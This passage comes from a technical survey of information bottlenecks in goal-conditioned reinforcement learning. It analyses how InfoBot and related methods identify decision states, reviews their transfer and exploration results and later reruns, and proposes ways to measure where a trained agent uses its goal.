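The junction can be dark on the map even though the turn there depends on the goal. This can happen when the agent passes the pillar on its goal's side and its decoder remembers that side. Swapping the goal only at the junction, without changing the agent's memory, then doesn't change the turn, but swapping it at the start of the episode does. Together, these results mean that information about the goal reached the junction through memory. The recorded profile doesn't show this because its scores accurately measure only what passes through Z at each step.

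The goal can also leak to the decoder without passing through Z, for instance because a programmer included it in the input to the recurrent network. Summing the KL scores can reveal this leak. If an agent reliably reaches any of 1,000 equally likely goals from a fixed start, and Z is the goal's only route to the decoder, the scores along its path must sum to at least about 10 bits on average. If they sum to 3 bits, the rest of the information came by another route. The pillar agent passes this test because its one bit did go through Z, but at an earlier step.

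The memoryless decoder of Modhe and colleagues prevents information from bypassing Z through memory, but any information about the agent's history that their encoder puts into Z raises the KL score without adding goal information. Their maps measure KL against a fixed unit Gaussian, so they cannot separate history from goal information. Measuring it against the average encoding over labels, with the agent's history held fixed, would separate them.

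InfoBot's LSTM gives it a memory that could carry goal information from earlier steps, and Goyal and colleagues report no test for such leaks. A dark cell on an InfoBot map therefore means that the agent takes in little goal information there, but its action may still depend on the goal.

### What the heatmaps show

The InfoBot paper contains one map of the score, from a Pac-Man-like maze in which the agent sees everything. Lighter cells have a higher divergence from the prior. The "goal" in this experiment is the output of a module that simulates possible futures, rather than a place in the maze. The experiment was meant to show that the agent uses this output only near decision points. The output changes with the agent's position as well as its destination, so the map shows where the agent relies on the module, which may not be where its destination matters. Goyal and colleagues give no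 scores, no threshold and no count of how many light cells are junctions, so readers can only judge the map by eye.

Modhe and colleagues show maps for a four-room grid and a small maze, with episodes of 30 steps. At a penalty weight of 0.001, some states stand out clearly. At a weight of 1, the agent learns less and the information can collapse. In the maze, when both agents can reach a similar range of places, their profile has sharper peaks than that of DIAYN, which rewards recognizable labels in every state. They write that the bright states match their own judgment of where the decision states are, but they don't say that they recorded that judgment before looking at the maps.

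Two details limit what we can conclude from these maps. The paper shows no map for a weight of 0.01, which worked best when the method was transferred to new mazes. Also, although the agent could use up to 32 labels, it learned only a few that led to distinct places, and the rest led to the same final states. The fewer labels the agent learns, the more forks the map is likely to miss.

The maps also weight labels differently from the exploration bonus that the same encoder later supplies. The maps average over the labels that actually bring the agent to a state, while the bonus is calculated as if every label were equally likely to do so, which the paper acknowledges is not true in general.

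### The junction counts

The only published numbers come from *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck*, where Goyal and colleagues measured how often their gated agent was near a junction when it read its goal. They trained the agents in mazes of two small rooms and ran them 500 times in mazes of twelve larger ones. The gated agent was near a junction or doorway in 76% (±6) of its readings, compared with 60% (±3) for InfoBot and 62% (±6) for an agent that could choose reading the goal as an action, at a small loss of reward. In a separate maze, where the gate controlled access to a slow planner, 72% of calls to the planner came near junctions and 28% in hallways.

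These figures mean little without the share of *all* steps that the agents spent near junctions, and the paper doesn't report it. If an agent spends 76% of its time near junctions, reading the goal at random moments would also give 76%. Elsewhere in the paper, the gated agent's overall reading rate in navigation is 20% of steps. If that rate applies here, the same 76% is compatible with very different behaviour:

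| Share of all steps near junctions | Chance of reading the goal near a junction | Chance of reading it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 7% |
| 60% | 25% | 12% |
| 76% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 17% | 48% |

The paper doesn't define "near" either, and the missing share depends heavily on that definition. If the agent walks nine cells from one doorway to the next, and "near" means the doorway and one cell on either side, a third of all steps are near a junction. With two cells on either side the share is 56%, and with three it is 78%, more than the gated agent's figure.

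InfoBot's 60% may be a baseline for the other agents. InfoBot reads its goal on every step, so if the researchers counted every reading, 60% is the share of its steps that fell near junctions. By that standard, the pay-to-look agent's 62% is about what random reading would give, and the gated agent is about twice as likely to read the goal on a step near a junction as on a step elsewhere, which would be a real but modest effect. But the paper doesn't say whether they counted every reading or only the steps where InfoBot's divergence exceeded some cut-off, in which case the 60% would not be a baseline.

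Even InfoBot's share might not apply to the other agents, because they take different paths. The gated agent reached the goal within 500 steps in 60% of episodes, InfoBot in 55% and the pay-to-look agent in 43%. If a successful episode takes about 100 steps and a failed one runs to the limit, about four-fifths of InfoBot's steps come from failed episodes. An agent stuck in the middle of a room would have a very different share from one going back and forth through a door.

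It is also unclear whether a doorway in these mazes is a decision state. The rooms form a chain and the goal is always in the last one, so every goal requires the same doors in the same order. An agent that knew the layout would need its goal only in the last room. The trained agents don't know the layout and see only a few cells ahead, so the goal's direction can still help them guess where the next door is. Their readings near doorways may therefore reflect a search for the next door rather than a choice between goals.

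A stronger test would use a maze where the necessary goal information of every cell is known. The alternating solution gives these values for the six-room maze of van Dijk and colleagues, including the peaks several cells in front of a doorway. A researcher could train a bottlenecked agent in that maze and compare its action-level profile with these values cell by cell, without having to decide which cells count as near a doorway. None of the three papers makes this comparison.

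## Using decision states for transfer and exploration

A researcher can use a bottlenecked agent in an unfamiliar maze in two ways. In direct transfer, the agent runs the same policy in the new maze without further training. In exploration, the researcher keeps only the encoder and uses its KL score as a bonus that rewards a new agent for visiting decision states while it learns the maze from scratch. Direct transfer works if the policy suits mazes it wasn't trained on, even if nobody can identify the decision states. For exploration to work, the encoder must detect decision states in new places, and those states must be worth visiting.

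### Running the trained policy in larger mazes

Goyal and colleagues trained InfoBot in FindObjS5, which has nine rooms, each three cells across, and tested it in versions with rooms of five cells (S7) and eight cells (S10). They compared it with a plain goal-conditioned agent and with a copy of InfoBot that had the same encoder and decoder but a penalty weight of zero. A year later, *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck*, which has the same lead author, repeated the test with InfoBot as a comparison method.

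| Test maze | Results from | Plain agent | InfoBot, weight 0 | InfoBot | Gated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindObjS7 | Goyal and colleagues, 2019 | 56% | 44% | 81% | – |
| FindObjS10 | Goyal and colleagues, 2019 | 36% | 24% | 61% | – |
| FindObjS7 | Goyal and colleagues, 2020 | 40% | – | 46% | 64% |
| FindObjS10 | Goyal and colleagues, 2020 | 24% | – | 22% | 52% |
| Six rooms, size 6 | Goyal and colleagues, 2020 | 66% | – | 72% | 82% |
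| Twelve rooms, size 10 | Goyal and colleagues, 2020 | 49% | – | 55% | 60% |

In the 2019 results, the penalty adds 37 points to the success rate of an otherwise identical network. The zero-weight copy did worse than the plain agent, so the split into encoder and decoder doesn't explain the gain. Oddly, all three agents score exactly 20 points less in S10 than in S7, though drops between separately measured success rates would normally differ by a few points. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or the spread for this comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of it is noise.

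In the 2020 results, InfoBot's lead over the plain agent in FindObj shrinks from 25 points to 6 in S7, and in S10 it is 2 points behind. These are averages over five runs, with error margins of 2 to 4 points. In the chains of rooms, InfoBot leads by 6 points. The test may have been harder in 2020, when an episode counted as a success only if the agent arrived within 500 steps. But InfoBot's results fell by 35 points in S7 and 39 in S10 between the two papers, compared with 16 and 12 for the plain agent.

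InfoBot's role also changed. It was the proposed method in 2019, when Goyal and colleagues reported the best of five penalty weights for each environment. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate performance. If all five weights were equally good and each average had a standard error of 10 points, the best of them would look about 12 points better than it really was. That could account for half of the original lead over the plain agent.

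The 2020 results also show that transfer depends on when the agent reads its goal. An agent that read the goal at random on half of its steps reached 38% in S7 and 12% in S10, below the plain agent, which always had the goal. The gated agent, which learned when to read it, reached 64% and 52%, the largest transfer gain in that paper. This gain comes from choosing when to use the goal, which is close to the original idea of a decision state.

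Goyal and colleagues also described how the transferred InfoBot agents behaved. In MultiRoom, the agent had learned to follow the wall. After training on two rooms, it solved nearly all mazes of ten small rooms, while the plain agent solved fewer than half. In FindObj, it went straight from doorway to doorway through the middle of each room, where it could see whether the object was there. In S10, the rooms are one cell wider than its field of view, so it can no longer see a whole room at once. Both habits work for almost any goal. Every goal in MultiRoom lies at the end of a chain of rooms, so success there shows that the penalty produces useful habits but is a weak test of whether the agent knows when to break them.

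A Pac-Man-like maze with forks and dead ends is a better test. Goyal and colleagues trained agents in a 6×6 maze and tested them in an 11×11 one. InfoBot reached the goal in 64% of episodes, compared with 15% for a goal-conditioned agent that was also given its position relative to the goal. An agent with a curiosity bonus, which rewards it for encountering things it predicts badly, reached the goal in 47% of episodes, and a feudal agent, in which one network sets subgoals for another, did so in 37%. These are averages over three runs, and the comparison did not include a copy of InfoBot with its bottleneck weight set to zero.

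The penalty also helped when the goal was a written instruction. On new maps, InfoBot earned 0.89 of the available reward for instructions that referred to nearby objects, while a goal-conditioned agent without a bottleneck earned 0.57. For instructions that required comparing objects across the whole map, such as finding the northernmost house, InfoBot earned 0.81 and the other agent earned 0.59.

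### Decision states as an exploration bonus

For exploration, Goyal and colleagues freeze the encoder and discard the decoder. A new agent then learns the new maze with the reward

r = r_env + κ KL(p_enc(·|s,g) ‖ q) / √c(s)

where r_env is the maze's own reward, c(s) is the number of times the new agent has visited the state, starting from 1, and κ sets the strength of the bonus. (The InfoBot paper writes β for κ, but κ has a different job from the penalty weight.) Dividing by √c(s) makes the bonus fade, so that the agent doesn't stand at a junction collecting it for ever.

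The bonus uses the KL to weight κ/√c(s) at each cell. Without the KL, κ/√c(s) is still useful as an ordinary visit-count bonus, which rewards the agent for going where it has seldom been. For the T-maze encoder described earlier, the KL is 0.80 nats at the junction, so the bonus there is 0.80κ on the first visit and 0.08κ on the hundredth. On an ideal stem, the KL is zero, so the bonus is zero from the first visit.

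A zero weight gives the new agent no incentive to move along the stem until it has reached the junction at least once. An agent that moves at random in four directions takes 60 moves on average to climb a five-cell stem and 840 to climb a twenty-cell stem. A plain count bonus rewards every new cell on the way. In the earlier example of a stem cell that scores 2 nats although the goal plays no part there, the bonus would be 2.5 times the bonus at the junction.

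Goyal and colleagues trained the encoder on two rooms and used it to help new agents in chains of three and five small rooms. With three rooms, InfoBot's bonus did slightly worse than visit counts or curiosity. With five, it reached 85%, while curiosity reached 54% and visit counts 0%. They concluded that a bonus fitted to the family of tasks scales better than a generic one.

Agents also learned faster in other games with an exploration bonus from an encoder trained on the Atari game Seaquest than with no bonus. This comparison cannot show whether the encoder helped, because a bonus based on visit counts alone might have worked as well.

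### What happened when others reran the exploration tests

Modhe and colleagues repeated the exploration experiments for their paper on IR-VIC, which learns from arbitrary labels instead of goals. They used their own version of InfoBot and trained every agent for about ten times as many steps. They added two controls that the InfoBot paper lacks. One is an encoder with random, untrained weights, scaled so that its bonus is about as large as the count bonus. The other is a hand-made bonus that gives extra reward at corners and doorways. They also added a harder maze, N6S25, which has six rooms of up to 25 cells. The encoders used in it were trained on mazes with two rooms of up to ten cells.

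| Bonus for the new agent | N3S4, original | N5S4, original | N3S4, rerun | N5S4, rerun | N6S25, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | – | – |
| VIME (reward for learning about the maze) | 54% | 0% | – | – | – |
| Curiosity | 95% | 54% | – | – | – |
| Visit counts | 95% | 0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.8% |
| InfoBot encoder | 90% | 85% | 99.9% | 79.1% | 9.9% |
| Random encoder | – | – | 99.9% | 98.8% | 79.5% |
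| Corners and doorways | – | – | – | – | 85.9% |
| DIAYN encoder | – | – | 99.7% | 95.4% | 0.1% |
| IR-VIC encoder | – | – | 99.3% | 99.4% | 92.9% |

On N5S4, InfoBot scored 79.1% in the rerun, close to its original 85%. It lost its advantage because the visit-count baseline rose from 0% in the original to 99.7% in the rerun.

The training budget is the most likely reason. The maze gives a reward only at the green square, so an agent that hasn't reached it scores zero however close it has come. A method can therefore go from 0% to nearly 100% with more steps. If so, InfoBot's bonus may still lead an agent to the goal sooner than counts do, which would matter when training steps are limited. Neither paper compares the two methods at several budgets, so this remains an open question.

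Tuning may also have contributed. Goyal and colleagues varied only the weight of the KL term for their method. A count bonus can also fail if its strength is wrong. If it is too weak, the agent wanders at random, and if it is too strong, the agent keeps exploring the maze after it has found the goal. Modhe and colleagues chose the settings of every method on a separate set of mazes. Because they changed the budget and the tuning at once, we can't tell from their results how much each mattered.

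The random encoder is the most direct test of what the KL contributes. It has no information about goals or junctions, yet on N5S4 it scored within a point of count-based exploration. In these mazes almost any positive weight on each cell is good enough, because the count drives exploration. InfoBot's trained weights did no better than random ones and were less reliable. Their standard error on N5S4 is 11.6 points, which over ten runs would mean a standard deviation of about 37 points. Eight runs that nearly always succeed and two that nearly always fail would give roughly these numbers.

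On N6S25, InfoBot's success rate is 9.9%, compared with 86.8% for counts, so multiplying the count bonus by the trained KL greatly reduced success. The 9.9% conflicts with the paper's text, where Modhe and colleagues write that InfoBot comes close behind IR-VIC and that the random encoder and DIAYN do much worse. They were describing average return as well as success, but a failed episode earns nothing, so an agent that fails nine times in ten can hardly have a high return.

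Two rows of the results may have been swapped. If InfoBot's score on N6S25 were 79.5% and the random encoder's 9.9%, most of the paper's text would match its results. The exception would be the remark that the corner-and-doorway bonus performs poorly, since that bonus scored 85.9%. Either way, InfoBot did not beat visit counts by more than a fraction of a point in any of the three mazes.

If the 9.9% is correct, there are two plausible causes. One is that a bonus concentrated on a few cells gives little help in crossing a wide, empty room, as with the long stem. But IR-VIC's bonus is also concentrated, and IR-VIC worked. The other is that InfoBot's encoder receives the goal's position relative to the agent, and in N6S25 the goal can be much further away than it ever was in training. If the means in the encoder's output grow in proportion to this distance, their contribution to the KL grows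 with its square, and the bonus would be largest far from the goal. IR-VIC's encoder receives one of a fixed set of labels, so it never receives an input of a new size. But DIAYN's encoder also receives labels, and DIAYN failed almost completely. No experiment has tested either explanation.

IR-VIC is the only method that beat visit counts on the large maze. It did so by 6.1 points, cutting failures from 13.2% to 7.1%. The standard errors of the two methods' results are 1.2 and 2.2 points, so the gap is about two and a half times its own standard error. Some of the gain may come from selection, because Modhe and colleagues chose the penalty weight by how well new agents performed on validation mazes, and in that comparison they kept the best of three encoders for each weight. Getting the same gain requires practice mazes with rewards, although the encoder itself learns without rewards.

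Later tests still support the claim that a penalty on goal information can help a policy transfer, but the gain may be nearer 6 points than 25, and it was absent in one of the four tests. With the longer training budget, InfoBot's decision states did not make a better exploration bonus than visit counts. Modhe and colleagues didn't rerun curiosity or VIME, so they didn't check InfoBot's reported lead over those methods on N5S4. They also didn't rerun the Pac-Man-like maze, where the reported gain from direct transfer was largest.

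### Where visit counts are not enough

Visit counts work well in the chains of rooms, because an agent that covers the whole floor will reach the goal. In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) give an example where visit counts are a poor guide. They computed the count bonus for each action from random experience in a small grid with a key and a locked door. The bonus was larger for walking into the corners than for picking up the key.

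Their own bonus also counts how often each *change* to the surroundings has occurred:

r = 1 / (N(s) + N(c))

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state and N(c) the number of times the agent has seen the change c. Walking is a common change and picking up a key is a rare one, so the key earns more. The agent first practises on this reward in several mazes, without any goal. In a new maze, its exploration policy stays fixed, and a second network learns corrections to it from the maze's own reward. The early behaviour of the new agent thus comes from the old policy directly, whereas InfoBot's encoder affects it only through the reward.

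A bonus for decision states wouldn't necessarily lead the agent to the key either. If every goal lies behind the door, the agent has to pick up the key whatever its goal, so that action belongs to its default policy and carries no goal information. The taxi's pick-up square has a score of zero for the same reason. The key becomes a decision state only if some goals lie on the near side of the door, where the agent doesn't need it. Similarly, in Modhe and colleagues' example of adding salt, the method cannot detect this useful subgoal if every dish needs salt.

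Exploration bonuses for decision states therefore suit mazes with real forks, many goals and too much area for count-based exploration to cover. None of the rerun tests used such a maze. Parisi and colleagues remark that learned exploration has no standard environments, measures or baselines, which helps explain how one paper could report 0% and another 99.7% for the same method in the same maze.

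### What theory predicts about a bottleneck and new tasks

Recent theory supports direct transfer more than it supports the exploration bonus. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, study agents that learn by imitating an expert on a sample of tasks and then face new ones. They prove that, with high probability, the gap in reward between the imitator and the best policy for each task is at most of the order of

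R H ( E_expert + E_opt + √( I |A| log(|A|/δ) / m ) + log(|Π| m/δ) / n )

R bounds the reward, H is the length of an episode, m is the number of tasks in the demonstrations, and n is the number of demonstrations per task. |A| and |Π| are the numbers of actions and candidate policies, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. E_expert is the rate at which the expert departs from the best policy, and E_opt is the imitator's error on the demonstrations. I is the mutual information between the task and the expert's internal state, which measures how much information the expert has about the particular task.

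Because of the square root, cutting I to a quarter halves that term, as would using four times as many tasks. Zisselman and colleagues cut I by hiding part of the scene from the expert. In a maze game, their human player saw only the area around the mouse and had to search for the cheese. The imitator saw the whole picture, but it also needed a memory, because a good search depends on where the player has already looked. They collected 20 demonstrations on each of 200 levels of this game, and did the same for a second game with locks and keys. In both games, imitators of the player with the restricted view did better on new levels than imitators of a player who saw everything. The result was the same for a robot that inserted pegs into holes, when the person steering it could not see the shape of the hole.

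The blindfold lowers the expert's return unless searching still solves the task and time doesn't matter. On the T, an expert who doesn't know the goal can try one end and then the other, which takes 8 moves if the first end is right and 14 if it isn't. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the average value is about 0.37, against 0.48 for an expert who knows the goal. This loss is part of E_expert, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. The same trade-off applies when choosing InfoBot's penalty weight.

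The quantity I is a single number for the expert's whole behaviour, and it covers everything the expert knows about the task, including the layout. The bound is therefore the same whether the expert uses that information at one junction or a little at every step. The bound gives a reason to penalize task information, but no reason to think that the places where some remains are good to explore.

Clauw, Polani and Catenacci Volpi (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a compressed code lets a policy handle new tasks without more training. They compress the agent's observations rather than its goal. Their bound on the error in new tasks depends on *excess information*, the information the code retains that doesn't help predict the policy's action.

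If the same idea holds for goals, the unused bit that an encoder can put into Z on the stem of the T is excess information. It does no harm in the training maze, but in a new maze the decoder may encounter a combination of Z and surroundings that was absent from training, where it has not learned to ignore Z. InfoBot's penalty avoids this problem by removing the unused bit.

Clauw and colleagues also propose a way to judge, before training an encoder, whether two tasks are similar enough for transfer. It combines a Shannon divergence between the action distributions for the two tasks with a distance between their rewards and dynamics. If the divergence is Jensen–Shannon, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, then for two equally likely goals its value in a state equals the goal information there, which is used to identify decision states. On the T, a policy for one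 goal therefore transfers to the other as far as the junction.

Experiments with a bottleneck on the whole observation also show that compression can help, but only if it is strong enough to remove information. In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents trained on three random mazes and then moved to a fourth. With a penalty weight of 0.05, they reached a near-optimal reward about twice as fast as agents without a bottleneck, but with a weight of 0.0001 they learned no faster. *Observations Meet Actions* reports that a bottlenecked encoder matched or beat other methods on simulated bodies whose physical properties changed after training. Both bottlenecks also limit what the agent knows about its state, so neither result is specifically about goal information.

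Rosas gives another reason to expect more excess information in larger problems. In a task where an agent has to keep a network of computers running, the coarsest code that still earned 99% of the full return retained a smaller share of the information about states and actions in larger networks. Each agent stayed in the same network, so this measures compression rather than transfer.

### Does the goal input still limit performance?

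A bottleneck on the goal can help only if how the agent uses its goal is part of the problem. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests this for agents that learn to navigate mazes from recordings. It replaces a learned goal code, of the kind proposed in *Dual Goal Representations*, with an exact one that lists the true walking distance from the goal to each of up to 256 landmarks. The exact code made no measurable difference in six of nine comparisons, raised success by 19.5 and 6.4 points in two others, and lowered it by 8.2 points in the last.

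They then damaged the exact code with noise. At the highest level of one kind of noise, the code ranked nearby goals almost perfectly but distant goals in roughly reverse order. Success in a large maze fell by only 5 or 6 points, within the margin of error. By contrast, adding a richer description of the agent's own coordinates raised success in that maze from 32% to 84% with one of the two learning algorithms.

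This doesn't mean that the agents could do without their goals, because the noise was the same every time a goal came up, so each goal kept a recognizable code even when the distances in it were wrong. The experiment removed geometry from the goal input but kept each goal's identity, whereas a bottleneck limits how well the agent can tell goals apart. The experiment does suggest that an agent's knowledge of its own position may be the tighter limit in mazes like these. InfoBot's goal input, an offset from the agent to the goal, contains both kinds of information, and none of its transfer tests separates them.

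In other tasks the agent uses its goal too little, and a penalty would make this worse. Zhou and colleagues found that robots trained on distant goals did worse at reaching nearby subgoals. They also mixed unrelated states into the training goals, which directly weakens the link between goal and action. This lowered success for every learning algorithm they tried, including those that use rewards.

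They then trained policies on distant goals while making them copy a teacher trained only on nearby ones. The student had to match both the teacher's actions and how those actions changed with small changes in the robot's state. Its success rose across a set of 16 locomotion and manipulation tasks, most of all where the robot had to arrange several objects. Matching the teacher's response to the *state* also made the student more responsive to the *goal*, because it could no longer rely on habits that depend on the state alone. InfoBot's penalty encourages such habits, which help an agent in a chain of similar rooms but cause trouble when the goal determines which of several objects to move first.

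## Measuring goal use in an agent trained without a bottleneck

Most developers train goal-conditioned agents without any penalty on goal information. Retraining such an agent with a bottleneck wouldn't show where the original uses its goal, because it would produce a different agent. The penalty removes unnecessary uses of the goal, such as a habit of passing a pillar on the goal's side, and someone inspecting the original may want to find those habits. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that retraining an agent to explain it may compromise its integrity and performance.

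*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) shows how much a penalty can change such a map. Wu and Sims trained agents in two small grid worlds, a frozen lake with holes and a path along a cliff, at a range of penalty weights starting from zero. In each cell, they measured the KL divergence between the agent's policy and its average policy over the grid. Without a penalty, the divergence was high and uneven. Under stronger penalties, it fell to almost nothing across much of the grid and stayed high only where mistakes are serious, such as beside the holes and the cliff. Their penalty applies to information about the agent's position, but a penalty on goal information should flatten a goal map in a similar way.

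### Swapping the goal in a fixed state

The goal-swapping procedure does not change the agent. With it, researchers can extend the action-level check on a bottlenecked agent to any network whose inputs they can set and whose action probabilities they can read.

1. Run the agent on its usual goals. In each state, save the network's input and count how often each goal brought the agent there.
2. Choose a state and feed its saved input to the network again, once for each goal, changing only the goal.
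3. Record the action probabilities for each goal.
4. Average them into a default policy, weighting each goal by its share of the visits to that state, and compute the goal information from the divergences as before.

If the goal input is an offset from the agent's position, step 2 has to recompute the offset for each goal.

For example, a maze has four equally likely goals. The agent starts in a room, and a two-cell corridor leads out of the room's north-east corner to a junction. An arm runs off on each side of the junction, and each arm forks to two goals. Swapping the goals in three of the cells gives these results:

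| Cell | Two left-hand goals | Two right-hand goals | Default policy | Goal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor of the room | north 100% | east 100% | north ½, east ½ | 1 bit |
| Corridor | forward 97% | forward 97% | forward 97% | 0 bits |
| Junction | left 90%, right 10% | right 90%, left 10% | left ½, right ½ | 0.53 bits |

In the corridor, the agent strays 3% of the time, but in the same way for every goal, so all four policies equal the default. At the junction, each goal's divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits.

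These figures depend on how often each goal comes up. If the left-hand goals made up nine-tenths of the episodes, the same network would score 0.21 bits at the junction. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make the general point that any amount of information about a goal is relative to the prior of whoever is trying to infer it. A profile should therefore list the goals and their frequencies.

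### Used and necessary goal information

On the open floor, the agent uses 1 bit of goal information, more than anywhere else in the table, but it needs none. Every goal lies beyond the north-east corner, so north and east are equally good first moves for all four. The goal-swapping procedure measures only the information the agent uses. To find how much it needs, the researcher also has to know how good each action is for each goal, either from the agent's critic or by trying the actions out.

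For each goal, the researcher lists the actions whose value is within a small tolerance of the best, because a critic is inexact and will rarely give two equally good actions the same value. If one action is on every goal's list, the necessary goal information in that state is zero. Otherwise, the alternating solution from the exact calculation gives the smallest amount of goal information needed.

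The comparison has to be made at the same level of reward. This agent uses less than the 1 bit a perfect agent needs at the junction because it turns the wrong way one time in ten. The least information that allows 90% correct turns is 0.53 bits, so the agent uses no excess information there, but it uses 1 bit more than it needs on the open floor.

Which actions count as good depends on how the reward defines reaching a goal. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, distinguish three common definitions. The agent may earn reward every time it visits the goal, only if it is there at an exact step, or if it arrives within a time limit. They prove that the best policies under these definitions can differ in the same environment. For example, one policy may cross a river by a risky jump and another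 by a slow bridge. If the agent in the example maze only had to arrive within fifty steps, with no discount for delay, a single wrong turn at the junction would not reduce its reward. It would still use 0.53 bits of goal information there, but it would need none on its first visit.

### Taking the goal away for one move

Another way to find out whether goal information matters in a state is to remove it there and measure the lost reward. The following test is a proposal, which does not appear to have been published in this form. The agent runs normally until it reaches the state. For one move, it acts on its default policy, and then it continues normally with its real goal. The expected loss is

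L(s) = Σ p(g|s) [π(a|s,g) − π₀(a|s)] Q(s,a,g), summed over goals and actions

where Q(s,a,g) is the return the agent itself goes on to earn after taking action a with goal g. The researcher doesn't have to calculate the default policy to act on it. It is enough to draw a second goal at random, in proportion to how often each goal brings the agent to that state, and take the move the agent would make for that goal.

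The loss is zero in the corridor and on the open floor. At the junction, the agent is three moves from its goal, as on the T, so the correct turn is again worth about 0.154 more than the wrong one. The agent turns correctly 90% of the time and the default policy does so 50% of the time, so the loss is 0.4 × 0.154, or about 0.06. Measuring it to within 0.01 would take roughly 80 pairs of episodes, with the substitution made in one episode of each pair.

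The loss and the goal information are connected. If Δ is the largest difference in value between any two actions in the state, then

L(s) ≤ Δ √(I/2), with the goal information I in nats

This holds because the loss for one goal is at most Δ times the total variation distance between the policy and the default, and Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2). Averaging over goals gives the result. At the junction the limit is 0.066, close to the actual loss. At a state with 0.01 bits of goal information, the loss is at most 6% of Δ. Low goal information therefore guarantees a small loss unless Δ is very large, as it is beside a cliff, but high goal information does not imply a large loss, as the open floor shows.

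The loss can also be negative. Suppose a wiring fault swapped the agent's left-hand and right-hand goals, so that it turned the wrong way 90% of the time. Its goal information at the junction would still be 0.53 bits, but acting on the default would raise its reward by 0.06. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole paths, showing that relabelling the goals doesn't change how much information a path gives about the goal, even if the agent no longer reaches any of them.

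The test can also show that a habit that looks useless has a use. Suppose the agent ignores its goal input at the junction and turns left if it remembers having gone north in the room. North and east are equally good routes on the map, but this agent uses its choice between them to remember where to turn. Following the default policy on the open floor would therefore send it down the wrong arm half the time, and the loss there would be about 0.045.

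### Difficulties with real agents

**State-goal pairs absent from training.** Some state-goal pairs never occur in training, such as the left arm with a right-hand goal, so the network's output for them is extrapolation. Weighting by p(g|s) excludes these pairs. A researcher who weights all goals equally should report them separately and run the agent from them. If the agent turns around and reaches the new goal, it is using the goal.

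Swapping 1,000 goals in 10,000 states takes 10 million passes through the network. That is manageable for a small policy, since the researcher does it once instead of at every training step, but it takes a lot of compute for a large one. The researcher can instead swap in a random sample of goals, which underestimates goal use on average, or train the learned default of Galashov and colleagues afterwards on the frozen agent's recorded behaviour, which overestimates it if anything. Together, the two methods give a range. During training, the discount makes the best default give less weight to later steps, but a researcher who only wants a measurement can leave the discount out.

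**Continuous actions.** A robot's action may be a steering angle. If its policy is Gaussian, the default is a mixture of one bell curve per goal, and the researcher can estimate the information by drawing actions and comparing their probabilities under each goal. Two equally likely goals whose mean angles lie one standard deviation either side of centre give 0.49 bits. If the policy has no randomness, the corridor would score 2 bits even if the steering angles for the four goals differed by only a thousandth of a degree, because an observer could identify the goal from the angle. Adding noise as large as an error the task tolerates removes this artefact. The default must also remain a mixture, because averaging a left turn and a right turn would steer the robot straight into the wall.

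Zhou and colleagues use a different measure for robots, the *goal Jacobian*, which is how fast the action changes as the goal moves slightly. They computed the goal's share of the network's total sensitivity to its inputs on 1,024 random state-goal pairs at each distance. This share fell as training goals became more distant, even when they tested the policy on nearby goals. They state that the Jacobian is a local probe and does not estimate goal information. At a junction, the Jacobian can be near zero even when goal information is high. Suppose the steering command is tanh(2x), where x is the goal's distance to the right in metres, and the goals are 3 metres to either side. The command is about −1 for one goal and +1 for the other, so the goal information is 1 bit. But the slope is only about 0.00005 at both goals, and it is large only near x = 0, where there is no goal.

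As with a bottlenecked agent, swapping the goal only at the junction misses the effect of any goal information already in the agent's memory. To measure the full effect, the researcher can replay the whole recorded walk through the network with the new goal from the first step, forcing the recorded moves. The network's memory is then what it would have been if an agent with that goal had taken this path.

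### Critical states: how much the action matters

A different line of work ranks states by how much the choice of action matters, without using a goal variable. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) wanted to show people the states a robot treats as critical, so that they could decide whether to trust it. By their first definition, a state is critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold, since the agent then strongly prefers a few actions. By their second, it is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average of all actions.

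The entropy rule does badly on the example agent. With its goal fixed, the agent's entropy is 0 bits on the open floor, 0.24 in the corridor and 0.47 at the junction, so the rule ranks the open floor first and the junction last. Huang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They trained their agents with a bonus for randomness, under which an agent would choose between north and east at random, and they found the value rule more reliable in practice. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a related measure, the difference between the policy's highest and lowest action scores. With action probabilities as the scores, the measure is 1.00, 0.96 and 0.90 for the same three cells, so it would mark all of them.

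Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, train an agent to decide when to act. It can hand any move over to a default policy for free, and it pays a penalty η whenever it takes control. They prove that the best agent takes control only where the *lazy-gap* exceeds η:

lazy-gap = value of the best action − average value of the default's actions

If the default moves at random, the lazy-gap has the same form as the value rule of Huang and colleagues. If the default is the agent's own policy averaged over goals, the lazy-gap is close to the substitution test, except that it compares the default with the best action rather than with what the agent actually does. Jacq and colleagues suggest random or known suboptimal defaults and do not consider one that lacks only the goal. Their full method trains a new agent, but a researcher can compute the gap from the critic of an existing one.

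*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) works with a fixed agent and needs only its observations and the ability to query its policy. It trains a second network, the mask, to replace at least a minimum share of the agent's moves with random ones while keeping the total reward as close as possible to the original. The moves the mask leaves alone are the critical ones. In Pong, it can randomize the paddle's moves while the ball is flying away, but not when the ball is about to arrive.

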